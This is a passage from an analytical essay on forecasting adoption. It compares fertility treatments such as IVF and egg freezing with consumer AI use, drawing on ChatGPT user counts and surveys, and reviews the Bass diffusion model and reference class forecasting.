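*Cultural determinants influence assisted reproduction usage in Europe* (Präg and Mills, 2017) examines whether approval matters by comparing 35 European countries around 2010. It compares the number of treatment cycles per woman of reproductive age with answers to a 2008 survey, in which people rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always) whether artificial insemination or IVF could be justified. These ratings measure approval of the treatment but don't directly measure beliefs about embryos.

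Average approval accounted for 62% of the variation in use between countries, and national wealth for 30%. When Präg and Mills modelled both together with the share of Protestants and of highly educated women in middle age, approval remained a strong predictor but wealth was no longer statistically significant. The Czech Republic, for example, had 10,473 cycles per million women aged 15 to 44 in 2012, about twice as many as Italy (5,480) or Britain (4,918), though both are richer. The share of Catholics in a country had no relationship with use, even though the Catholic Church opposes IVF.

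(One of the paper's headline numbers needs correcting. It reports 382 extra treatments per million women for each 1% rise in GDP per head, but the model uses the logarithm of GDP, so a 1% rise corresponds to about 4.)

These results do not prove that approval causes use, and the effect could easily run the other way. Where IVF is common, more people know someone who has had it. In Navigator Research's *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal*, 92% of those who knew an IVF user wanted it to be legal, against 72% of those who did not. IHPL found a similar pattern in Verasight's poll, with 66.7% of people who had experienced infertility supporting unrestricted IVF and 54.8% of others. (Both figures are above the poll's overall 52.9%, which is impossible unless IHPL calculated them on a different basis.)

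Präg and Mills also had no measure of what patients paid. Voters who approve of IVF may fund it generously, so some of the apparent effect of approval may be an effect of price. Foreign patients also complicate the comparison, since they will account for some of the Czech cycles. The link between approval and use was stronger in richer countries, which suggests that approval does little where people or governments cannot afford the treatment.

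Präg and Mills scored each country on how many kinds of treatment it allowed and to whom, and the score explained none of the variation in use. Yet they cite earlier work that found higher IVF use in European countries with more liberal eligibility rules. Their score may be a poor measure of the rules that affect most people, because it gives a point each for surrogacy, sex selection and insemination after a partner's death, which few patients need.

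### Patients who keep quiet

Stigma can still lead patients to keep fertility treatment secret after most people have stopped disapproving of it, and some patients have good reason to. *Development and Validation of A Decision-Making Donor Conception Questionnaire*, a study of infertile couples in Iran, reports that couples who have a child from donated eggs or sperm face great prejudice from relatives, friends and society. In *The Lived Experience of Couples Undergoing In Vitro Fertilisation in Greece*, a small interview study, couples described both supportive and unsupportive reactions from people around them.

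Neither study counts the patients who hide their treatment, and clinic registers do not record whom a patient has told. But Pew's figures allow a rough check. Between 2017 and 2019, 10% of American women aged 15 to 44 had received some fertility service, and 43% of those had taken drugs to improve ovulation, which makes 4.3% of all women. Someone who knows 50 women of that age, chosen at random, would have this chance of knowing at least one who had taken the drugs:

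1 − 0.957^50 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

In 2023 only 42% of adults told Pew that they had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had. Treatment is concentrated among better-off women, and people tend to befriend others like themselves, so some social circles contain many patients and others none. Some respondents may also not count a course of pills as fertility treatment. Even so, the figure is low enough that some patients are probably keeping their treatment private. Women were more likely than men to know of a case (47% against 37%). Since men and women share families and workplaces, patients may be confiding mainly in women.

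People seem to be getting less secretive about fertility treatment. The 42% was up from 33% five years earlier, while the share of women who had used fertility services stayed roughly level from the early 2000s to 2019. More openness would explain the increase, but so would a rise in treatment after 2019.

Secrecy can slow adoption, because a patient who tells nobody can't recommend a clinic or show a friend that the treatment is bearable. People who hide their treatment from friends may also hide it from an interviewer, so surveys can undercount it, but clinics report their cycles whether or not patients talk about them. Surveys may also undercount AI use where people expect colleagues to think less of them for it, a problem that providers' own counts avoid.

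### From intention to behaviour

Stated interest in egg freezing can far exceed its use. In *Assessing Osteopathic Medical Students' Knowledge, Attitude, and Perspective*, 66 of 113 American medical students (58%) said that they or their partner would consider freezing eggs. American clinics carried out 39,269 egg-freezing cycles in 2023, and roughly 2.2 million American women turn 35 each year. At that rate, fewer than 2% of women would ever freeze their eggs, even if every cycle were for a different woman.

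Medical students are not typical, because they train until about 30 and can expect high incomes. But even if they were ten times as likely as other women to freeze their eggs, the share who did so would be under 20%, a third of the share who said they would consider it. Saying they would consider it committed them to little, and the question mentioned neither a price nor an age.

Following the same people over time is a stricter test. Paying to freeze eggs is a far stronger signal of interest in a later child than a survey answer, yet only 38% of the patients in the 10-to-15-year American study had returned to use their eggs. The others may have been sincere, and a survey on the day of freezing could not have identified who would return.

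People also say what they would do without knowing much about the treatment. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, a survey of more than 6,000 people in six European countries, found that respondents viewed IVF favourably but were too optimistic about its success. It cites an earlier study of 10,045 people who were trying to conceive, in which those who knew more about fertility were more likely to hold negative beliefs about treatment. Some people who tell pollsters they would use IVF would therefore change their minds once they learned more about it at a first appointment.

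Stated intentions are more useful for ranking products than for predicting how many people will use them. Most respondents overstate their willingness for similar reasons, so the errors partly cancel when services are compared within the same survey. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, respondents were much more willing to use SAT courses than PGT-P, and more willing to use PGT-P than gene editing. That order is more likely to hold than any of the three percentages.

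## Surveys and usage data on consumer AI

Data on consumer AI adoption come from company announcements and from surveys that ask people what they use. AI companies choose which user counts to publish, whereas fertility clinics must report their treatments by law. The data also cover only a short period, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Growth in users

OpenAI usually counts weekly users, the people who used ChatGPT at least once in a given week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference on 6 October 2025 that the number had grown from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). The 100 million figure dates from the November 2023 conference. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the total at 1.2 billion.

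Growing from 100 million to 800 million takes three doublings. ChatGPT did it in 23 months, so each doubling took 7.7 months. The next 11.8 months brought only a 1.5-fold rise, which gives a doubling time of:

11.8 × ln(2) / ln(1.5) ≈ 20 months

The logit growth rate also requires a number of possible users. About 6 billion people are online, so the share using ChatGPT each week rose from 1.7% to 13.3% and then to 20%. For the second rise, the rate is:

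(ln(0.2/0.8) − ln(0.133/0.867)) / 0.98 ≈ 0.50 a year

| Interval | Weekly users | Doubling time | Logit growth rate per year | Users added per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to October 2025 | 100 million to 800 million | 7.7 months | 1.15 | 30 million |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 20 months | 0.50 | 34 million |

The growth rate more than halved by either measure, although ChatGPT added slightly more people each month than before. Using the world population of 8.2 billion instead barely changes the logit rates, which become 1.13 and 0.47.

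If this slowdown reflects a ceiling, a logistic curve through all three counts puts that ceiling at about 1.4 billion weekly users, or nearly a quarter of the people online. But three points are too few to test such a curve, and it fits the counts between them badly. For late July 2026, the curve gives about 1.15 billion users, but OpenAI had only just announced 1 billion.

Those in-between counts suggest that growth slowed more sharply and then suddenly recovered. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, which implies a doubling time of nine months from then until October. The doubling time lengthened to about 30 months between October and the end of July, and the total then rose by a fifth in two months.

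Part of that last jump may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. Its September announcement refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of products other than ChatGPT. In early December the company said ChatGPT alone had over 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If ChatGPT reached that number only in December, its growth since October 2025 implies a doubling time of 24 months.

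Competition may explain some of the slowdown, as CTV News reported in July. Alphabet says its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). That is a doubling time of 19 months and, assuming the same 6 billion possible users, a logit growth rate of 0.50, the same as ChatGPT's. The sizes of the two totals are not comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app once in four weeks. We also cannot add them, because many people use both.

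Surveys avoid that overlap. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a national sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* reported that 54.6% did in August 2025, up 10 percentage points in a year. The latest figure in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, is 60.8% for August 2026.

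The logit growth rate therefore fell from 0.40 in the year to August 2025 to about 0.26 in the year after. But without the August 2026 wave of the survey, the US data would show no slowdown. The quarterly series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, rises from 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a logit growth rate of 0.41.

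That wave looks odd in other ways. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used AI for their jobs in May and 40.5% in August. With about 4,500 people in an average wave, chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large. A regular summer dip is also unlikely, since overall use rose between spring and summer in 2025. August respondents may have differed from May respondents in a way the weighting did not correct.

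The closest measure of consumer AI adoption is the rate of generative AI use outside work. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows that this rate rose from 45.9% to 54.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, a logit growth rate of 0.36.

### From trying a chatbot to relying on one

A claim that half of Americans use AI can cover anyone from people who asked one question last month to people who have a chatbot open all day. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, separates several levels of use. An Ipsos (2026) poll of 2,021 adults, run with the research group Epoch AI, adds a figure for weekly use.

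| American adults who | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for any purpose (ages 18 to 64) | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Used an AI service in the past week | 50% | March 2026 |
| Use chatbots | 49% | February 2026 |
| Use chatbots daily | 24% | February 2026 |
| Use chatbots for medical advice | 20% | February 2026 |
| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | February 2026 |
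| Use chatbots for companionship | 4% | February 2026 |

About half of chatbot users use them daily, and about two-fifths have asked them for medical advice. Asking for advice does not necessarily mean relying on it, and Pew's question does not distinguish someone who looked up a rash and then saw a doctor from someone who stopped taking a drug because a chatbot advised it.

People who tried a chatbot once and gave up are harder to identify in these figures. From 2023 to 2025, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, a measure that would include them, and the share who had rose from 18% to 34%. The share was 44% in 2026, but Pew had changed the question to cover several chatbots, so the increase from 2025 is less certain.

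The most serious uses of AI can stay rare while overall use grows. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI. Much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

The two computer scientists argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The increase came from a product decision, so a forecaster would have been wrong to attribute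 it to users' growing confidence.

### Why the counts disagree

In the table, slightly more Americans used AI in the past week than use chatbots at all, which is impossible if both questions measured the same thing. One likely reason is that "AI service" is a broader term than "chatbot". Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, and some of these adults may count that as using AI.

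The way a pollster recruits respondents also affects the results. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online survey from late 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 participants (60%) had used AI in the past week. Three months later, the Ipsos poll found 50%, using a panel recruited from randomly drawn postal addresses. Weekly use probably did not fall by ten points that winter. People who sign up for online surveys are more likely to use AI.

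Estimates can jump even within a single survey series. The polling firm SSRS found weekly AI use of 52% in February 2026 and 65% in May (*AI Usage in America*, 2026). That is a logit growth rate of more than 2 a year, about five times what Bick and colleagues found over the year to that spring, so a change in method seems a likelier explanation than a change in behaviour. In the October wave of *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Epoch AI included an invented service in the list and removed respondents who claimed to have used it.

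Company user counts are higher than survey estimates. According to Ipsos, 31% of American adults used ChatGPT in a given week in March 2026, which is about 82 million people. OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users worldwide at the time. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated in 2025 that 15.7% of visits to the ChatGPT website came from the United States. Applying that share to the worldwide total gives about 141 million American users, 1.7 times the survey estimate.

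The poll excludes teenagers, but they are too few to account for the whole gap. Even if all of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 used ChatGPT weekly, 38 million users would still be missing. Americans may also visit more often than other people do, in which case their share of visits overstates their share of users.

Double counting is another possible explanation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by cookies, the small files a website leaves in a browser. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in would count as two people, much as a patient who registers at two clinics can count twice in the British register. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 1.2 billion are duplicates,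 or whether the method has changed since.

A constant rate of duplication would not affect the doubling times. But if OpenAI added logged-out visitors to its public totals at some point between 2023 and 2026, growth was slower than it looks.

### Free access and the paying minority

ChatGPT has always had a free version, so we can't compare its uptake with an earlier period when everyone had to pay. But a subscription fee does not stop the half of American adults who haven't tried it from doing so. Price affects how much people use beyond the free version, and few use much beyond it.

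| Date | Paying users | Weekly users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| February 2026 | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports, and the February figures come from DoNews. The December count comes from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal reports that the number of subscribers roughly doubled in nine months, but warns that the earlier total of 50 million left out business customers. Adding the 9 million paying business users that OpenAI announced in February to that total lowers the increase to about 69%, which is still twice the 33% growth in weekly users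 over the same months.

The share of ChatGPT users who pay fell while the product was growing fastest, probably because new users were only mildly interested in it, and has since doubled. The product and its range of prices also changed over this period. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a $500 monthly plan, which is now the top of that range. OpenAI has also begun to earn money from people who don't subscribe. It says its advertising pilot reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks.

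Epoch AI's poll with Ipsos found that subscribers use AI for work more than free users do, and that subscribers whose employers pay use it for work the most. This doesn't show that a subsidy causes heavier use, because employers buy subscriptions for the staff who have the most use for them. Data on insured IVF patients have the same selection problem.

### A suspension in Italy and rules on AI therapy

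The clearest test of a legal restriction took place in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

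The ban therefore seems to have delayed determined users by a few days. But programmers are unusually good at getting around blocks, and the study measured their output, not how many of them used ChatGPT. Casual users might have waited out the four weeks.

Newer rules target particular uses. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, to make clear that the chatbots are not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The two laws should affect uptake differently, because Illinois prohibits a use while California sets conditions on a product that stays legal.

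National surveys could not detect the effect of either. Illinois has less than 4% of the US population. If 10% of adults everywhere use chatbots for emotional support and the law stopped all such use in Illinois, the national figure would fall only to 9.6%. The likely effect is even smaller, because the law covers services that companies offer as therapy, and people in Illinois can still turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support.

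### Use despite disapproval and doubt

Admitting to AI use can damage a person's reputation at work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants who imagined using AI for a task expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used another tool, and were less willing to tell anyone. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. In a simulated hiring decision, people who rarely used AI tended to avoid candidates who used it, but frequent users preferred them.

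The penalty should therefore shrink as more managers use AI. Meanwhile, it may discourage people from admitting they use AI more than from using it, because they can get a chatbot's help with an email without telling anyone.

General disapproval has not prevented growth either. In Pew's survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. People under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet 48% of those under 30 expected harm to society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. A forecaster who treated approval as an upper limit on use, as the IVF polls might suggest, would have underestimated AI adoption.

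Doubts about accuracy don't stop people from using AI either. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports June 2025 Census Bureau data showing that 35% of households used AI to find information, but only 14% of people trusted what it told them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes any household where someone used AI, while the second is a share of individuals. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless many people use answers they don't fully trust.

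That can be sensible. Someone who asks for a recipe or a draft letter can see at once whether the answer is any good, and a bad one wastes a minute. People who ask for medical advice often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, yet a fifth of adults ask for it. Pew has no comparable earlier figure for medical use, so we can't tell whether known errors have slowed its growth.

### Forecasts of adoption

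OpenAI aimed to have 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026), but The Information reported on 28 July 2026 that ChatGPT was still approaching that number. The target was close to what the earlier trend implied. Starting from 800 million in October 2025, a doubling time of 7.7 months gives 1.03 billion by 31 December. The actual number was probably about 860 million, so the target was about 17% too high. Extending the same trend to September 2026 gives 2.3 billion, almost twice the total OpenAI announced.

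Slower precedents, by contrast, would have led forecasters to underestimate the speed of adoption. By Epoch AI's extrapolation from household technologies such as electricity and the microwave, ChatGPT would have taken about 12 years to reach half of Americans, but AI services as a group took less than four.

Epoch AI also fitted an S-curve to the share of American businesses paying for AI, using records from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards. The share was approaching 40% in mid-2025, and the curve projected about 80% by 2028. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). With steady logistic growth, the share would have been about 55% by then to reach 80% at the end of 2028, or about 61% to reach it at the beginning. Adoption is therefore on course or a little behind the forecast. Epoch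 AI suspects that Ramp's customers adopt new products early, in which case the share among all businesses is lower.

Expert panels have mostly made forecasts for later dates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, up from 4.1% in November 2024. If the logit of the share rose at a constant rate, the share would reach about 6.4% by August 2026. Bick and colleagues' tracker recorded 6.3% in May, almost exactly on that path, and 5.3% in August, well below it.

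The same panel expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%. Pew's later survey casts doubt on even the 6% starting point, since it found that only 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support at all. The institute's choice of survey could determine whether the forecast is judged correct.

### Individual use and wider effects

A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but an office that wants to benefit from it may have to change who checks the work, who is responsible for mistakes and what it hires people to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

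This is compatible with more than a billion people using chatbots every week, because it concerns the effects of that use. In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it for only 5.3% of all work hours, and it saved time equal to 2.1% of all work hours. If the workers who used it work average hours, they saved an average of about 5% of their time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. The saved time raises output only if workers or their employers find something useful to do with it.

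Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption at work "widespread but shallow". They found that workers used AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half did. People doing very similar work made different choices, so whether someone uses AI can't depend only on whether it can do the task.

Employers account for some of the difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared workers and firms in the United States and Europe and found large gaps in AI adoption, both across the Atlantic and among European countries. The mix of workers and firms explained an important part of these gaps. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Encouragement may increase adoption, but managers may also find it easier to encourage staff who already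 use chatbots.

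## Studies of forecasting new products from old ones

Marketing researchers have long tried to forecast a new product's sales from the records of older ones. Many use the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969. It uses three numbers to describe an adoption curve, and a forecaster can take some of them from earlier products.

### The Bass model

The model assumes that people adopt a product for one of two reasons: outside influence, such as advertising, or the influence of people who already have it. In each period:

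new adopters = (p + qF)(M − N)

Here M is the number of people who will eventually adopt, N is the number who have already adopted, and F = N/M. The strength of outside influence is p, and the strength of existing users' influence is q. Of the M − N people who have yet to adopt, a fraction p + qF do so in the period.

Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006), in *Research on Innovation*, put the average p at about 0.03 and the average q at about 0.4, with q varying a great deal. They drew on earlier reviews, including Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, which covered 213 applications. Suppose that 1,000 households will eventually buy a product:

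- Year 1: (0.03 + 0.4 × 0) × 1,000 = 30 buyers
- Year 2: (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.030) × 970 ≈ 41 buyers, making 71 in all
- Year 3: (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.071) × 929 ≈ 54 buyers, making 125 in all

By the third year, the influence of existing users accounts for nearly half of new purchases. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the time of peak sales as ln(q/p)/(p + q), or 6.0 years here, for a continuous version of the model in which adopters influence others immediately. Sales in the year-by-year version peak in year eight because buyers do not influence anyone until the following year.

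A high q does not prove that people imitate each other. Hauser and colleagues point out that an S-shaped curve can also arise because a product gradually becomes affordable to more people.

The basic model also counts each adopter once and assumes nobody stops. The number of people who freeze their eggs in a year therefore roughly matches the model's count of new adopters. A count of weekly chatbot users is closer to N minus everyone who has stopped. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts people who stop.

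### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A change in one of the three numbers can offset changes in the others. In the table below, curve A continues the example above. Curve B has twice the ceiling, M = 2,000, with p = 0.0155 and q = 0.34.

| Year | Total buyers, curve A (ceiling 1,000) | Total buyers, curve B (ceiling 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 31 |
| 2 | 71 | 72 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 | 195 | 194 |
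| 5 | 282 | 282 |
| 7 | 497 | 523 |
| 10 | 808 | 1,034 |
| 15 | 984 | 1,770 |

After five years of perfect data, a forecaster could not tell whether 28% or 14% of the eventual buyers had bought. Even in year seven, the totals differ by only 5%, a gap that a recession or a change in counting could easily hide.

The same problem occurs with real data. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the model to 12 innovations as later observations came in. On average, each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. At that rate, doubling the number of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 43%. They also note that the estimated ceiling is often close to the latest count, so a forecaster who fits the curve early will tend to conclude that growth is nearly over.

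They then simulated products that followed the Bass model exactly apart from random noise. In realistic conditions, the usual fitting method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. For six innovations, the extra parameters in more flexible models made the estimates drift more as data accumulated.

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether the curve is skewed towards early or late adoption, so a forecaster cannot just add 20% to every fitted ceiling.

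A slowdown is also weak evidence of a ceiling. According to Hauser and colleagues, sales of new household durables often level off suddenly after rapid growth, then go through a trough that lasts about five years on average. Growth after the slowdown is erratic. Someone who fitted an S-curve during the trough could mistake a temporary slowdown for the end of growth.

The usual advice is to estimate the ceiling from something other than sales. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, suggest surveying long-term purchase intentions, which leaves only p and q to estimate from sales. But in surveys on IVF and egg freezing, far more people were willing to consider treatment than ever had it, so a ceiling based on a survey could be several times too high.

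Uptake of other products in the same country may be a better guide. *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries* combined data on many products and countries, which substantially improved forecasts, especially for a product's first years in a new country. The uptake of other products in a country was relatively more useful for explaining how far a new one would spread there.

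### Tests of forecasting by analogy

Before launch there are no sales data to fit a model to, so forecasters borrow p and q from a similar product. In one well-known case, managers had to judge whether satellite television would spread like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable, and the forecast did well, but the researchers had only five later observations to check it against.

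Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, ran a much larger test. They fitted the Bass model to 23 older American products, such as video recorders and fax machines, using only sales up to 1995. They used the results to forecast annual sales of 21 newer products, including digital cameras and smartphones, and checked 210 yearly forecasts. To find similar products, they compared 13 features, including portability, launch date and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy the product.

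The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of each product's average annual sales. The last column leaves out personal video recorders, for which several methods had very large errors.

| Source of p and q | Average error | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, in hindsight | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| The best single analogy, in hindsight | 30.1% | 29.8% |
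| All 23 older products | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| The 5 most similar | 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Regression on product features | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| The 3 most similar | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| One chosen at random | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| Averages from two published lists | 69.0% and 103.1% | 70.2% and 89.7% |

Even the better methods were typically wrong by about half a million units a year for a product that sells an average of a million. These figures understate the errors a real forecaster would make, because Goodwin and colleagues took each new product's ceiling from its actual sales, which a forecaster would not have had.

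Forecasts based on several analogies were clearly more accurate than those based on one. When the researchers picked older products at random, the error fell as they averaged more of them, but using more than five or six helped little.

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than those based on a random one, and there was no strong evidence that using the three or five most similar products beat using the same number chosen at random. Some of the 13 features used to measure similarity may have been irrelevant and obscured the useful ones. The randomly chosen products were all consumer electronics, so the result does not show that any kind of product would do.

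But a product from the same industry may not be a much better guide either. Goodwin and colleagues examined 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference between the groups' p and q values once they allowed for launch date, ceiling and length of record. This makes it less odd to compare a medical treatment with software, but it also removes one obvious way to choose a comparison.

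The age of the analogies mattered more. The newer products had higher values of q, and the regression method underestimated those values by 0.26 on average. With p at 0.03, raising q from 0.4 to 0.66 moves the continuous model's peak from 6.0 years to about 4.5. A forecaster who relies on older products may therefore underestimate how fast a new one will spread, even if the products are otherwise alike.

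Analogies have also helped to predict decisions. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict what people would decide in eight conflicts. Some experts used their unaided judgement. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was to the new conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from these ratings and matches.

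The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts based on structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more about such conflicts, so the analogies might not account for all of the improvement. Wharton Magazine's *How to decide U.S. policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* later gave 60% as the method's overall accuracy, but that was the result for the best subgroup only.

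The evidence from both studies supports using more than one analogy, though the evidence from the conflicts is weaker because the experts who thought of several analogies were not a random group. Choosing among a few possible decisions is also easier than forecasting ten years of sales.

### Construction projects

Reference class forecasting has its best record in construction, where it usually corrects an estimate that planners have already made. In an invented example, planners expect a railway to cost £100 million and will accept a 20% chance of going over budget. If 80% of similar past projects overran their estimates by no more than 40%, the planners should budget £140 million. The traditional alternative is a fixed allowance, often 10%, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*.

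*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with the most common alternatives on real projects and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration.

Similarity seems to help more with projects than it did with electronics. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which features make projects comparable, then tested the top six on 52 real projects. Matching projects on one feature improved duration forecasts by 2.2 percentage points on average, and matching on five improved them by 6.9. For cost, the gains were 1.1 and 3.8 points. Adding a sixth feature reduced both gains slightly, perhaps because each reference class then contained too few projects. The results are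 preliminary and the gains modest.

Government practice provides some evidence too. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain, which used reference class forecasting, beat its target probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States fell short by 17%. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Beating the target is also an imperfect result, because planners who aim for an 80% chance of staying within budget and succeed 90% of the time are probably setting their budgets too high.

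The method can also fail on a particular project. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* examines the method's inaccuracy for one such project, the Signalling Programme. One failure does not refute a method that gives probabilities, but being accurate on average does not help the people paying for that project.

Adoption is harder to forecast than cost overruns. A finished railway has a final cost, but IVF, egg freezing and embryo testing are still spreading, and nobody knows how many people will eventually use them. Overruns also have a common measure, while the share of possible users who take up IVF depends on who counts as a possible user. Britain's Department for Transport could sort completed projects into groups with statistically similar risks of overrun, but three related fertility technologies are too few to sort this way.

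Railway planners also borrow less from past cases than adoption forecasters do. They start with an estimate based on their own route and ground conditions, and use past projects only to correct the usual error in such estimates. To do the same, an adoption forecaster would need a good sample of old adoption forecasts and their results, but the surviving fertility forecasts are mostly the startling ones. Without such a sample, the forecaster has to borrow the whole adoption curve from an earlier product.

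### Who chooses the class?

Defenders of reference class forecasting argue that comparison with similar outside cases restrains wishful thinking. IGCC's *Revenge of the experts building better conflict predictions* makes a similar case for forecasts of war. According to Flyvbjerg, the American Planning Association endorsed the method for planners in 2005.

Academics disagree about why projects overrun. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, reports that a critic named Love accused Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception. Flyvbjerg replied that research shows the method works. The cause matters less to a forecaster than to a government trying to prevent overruns, because past overruns help predict future ones whatever caused them, as long as the causes persist.

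A more serious objection is that wishful thinking can still influence the choice of reference class. Imagine a fertility service that 1% of possible users have adopted. A sceptic could cite British IVF births, whose logit growth rate of 0.04 a year would take the service to 1.5% in ten years. Its seller could cite American embryo testing between 2014 and 2019, whose rate of 0.31 a year would take the service to 18% over the same period. Both would be using real data, and each could call the other's comparison superficial.

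People can choose poor analogies without being dishonest. Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that people favour analogies that are recent or easy to recall, and that their first choice can keep influencing them after they see a better one. Companies also tend to leave out their failed products. In *Forecasting new products part 2 by analogy* (2014), the software firm SAS lists this among the worst practices. Servranckx and colleagues warn that letting project managers choose the criteria can bring back the subjective view that the method was meant to replace.

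Some rules would reduce this freedom:

1. Write down what qualifies a technology for the class, and which measure of adoption to use, before looking at any curves.
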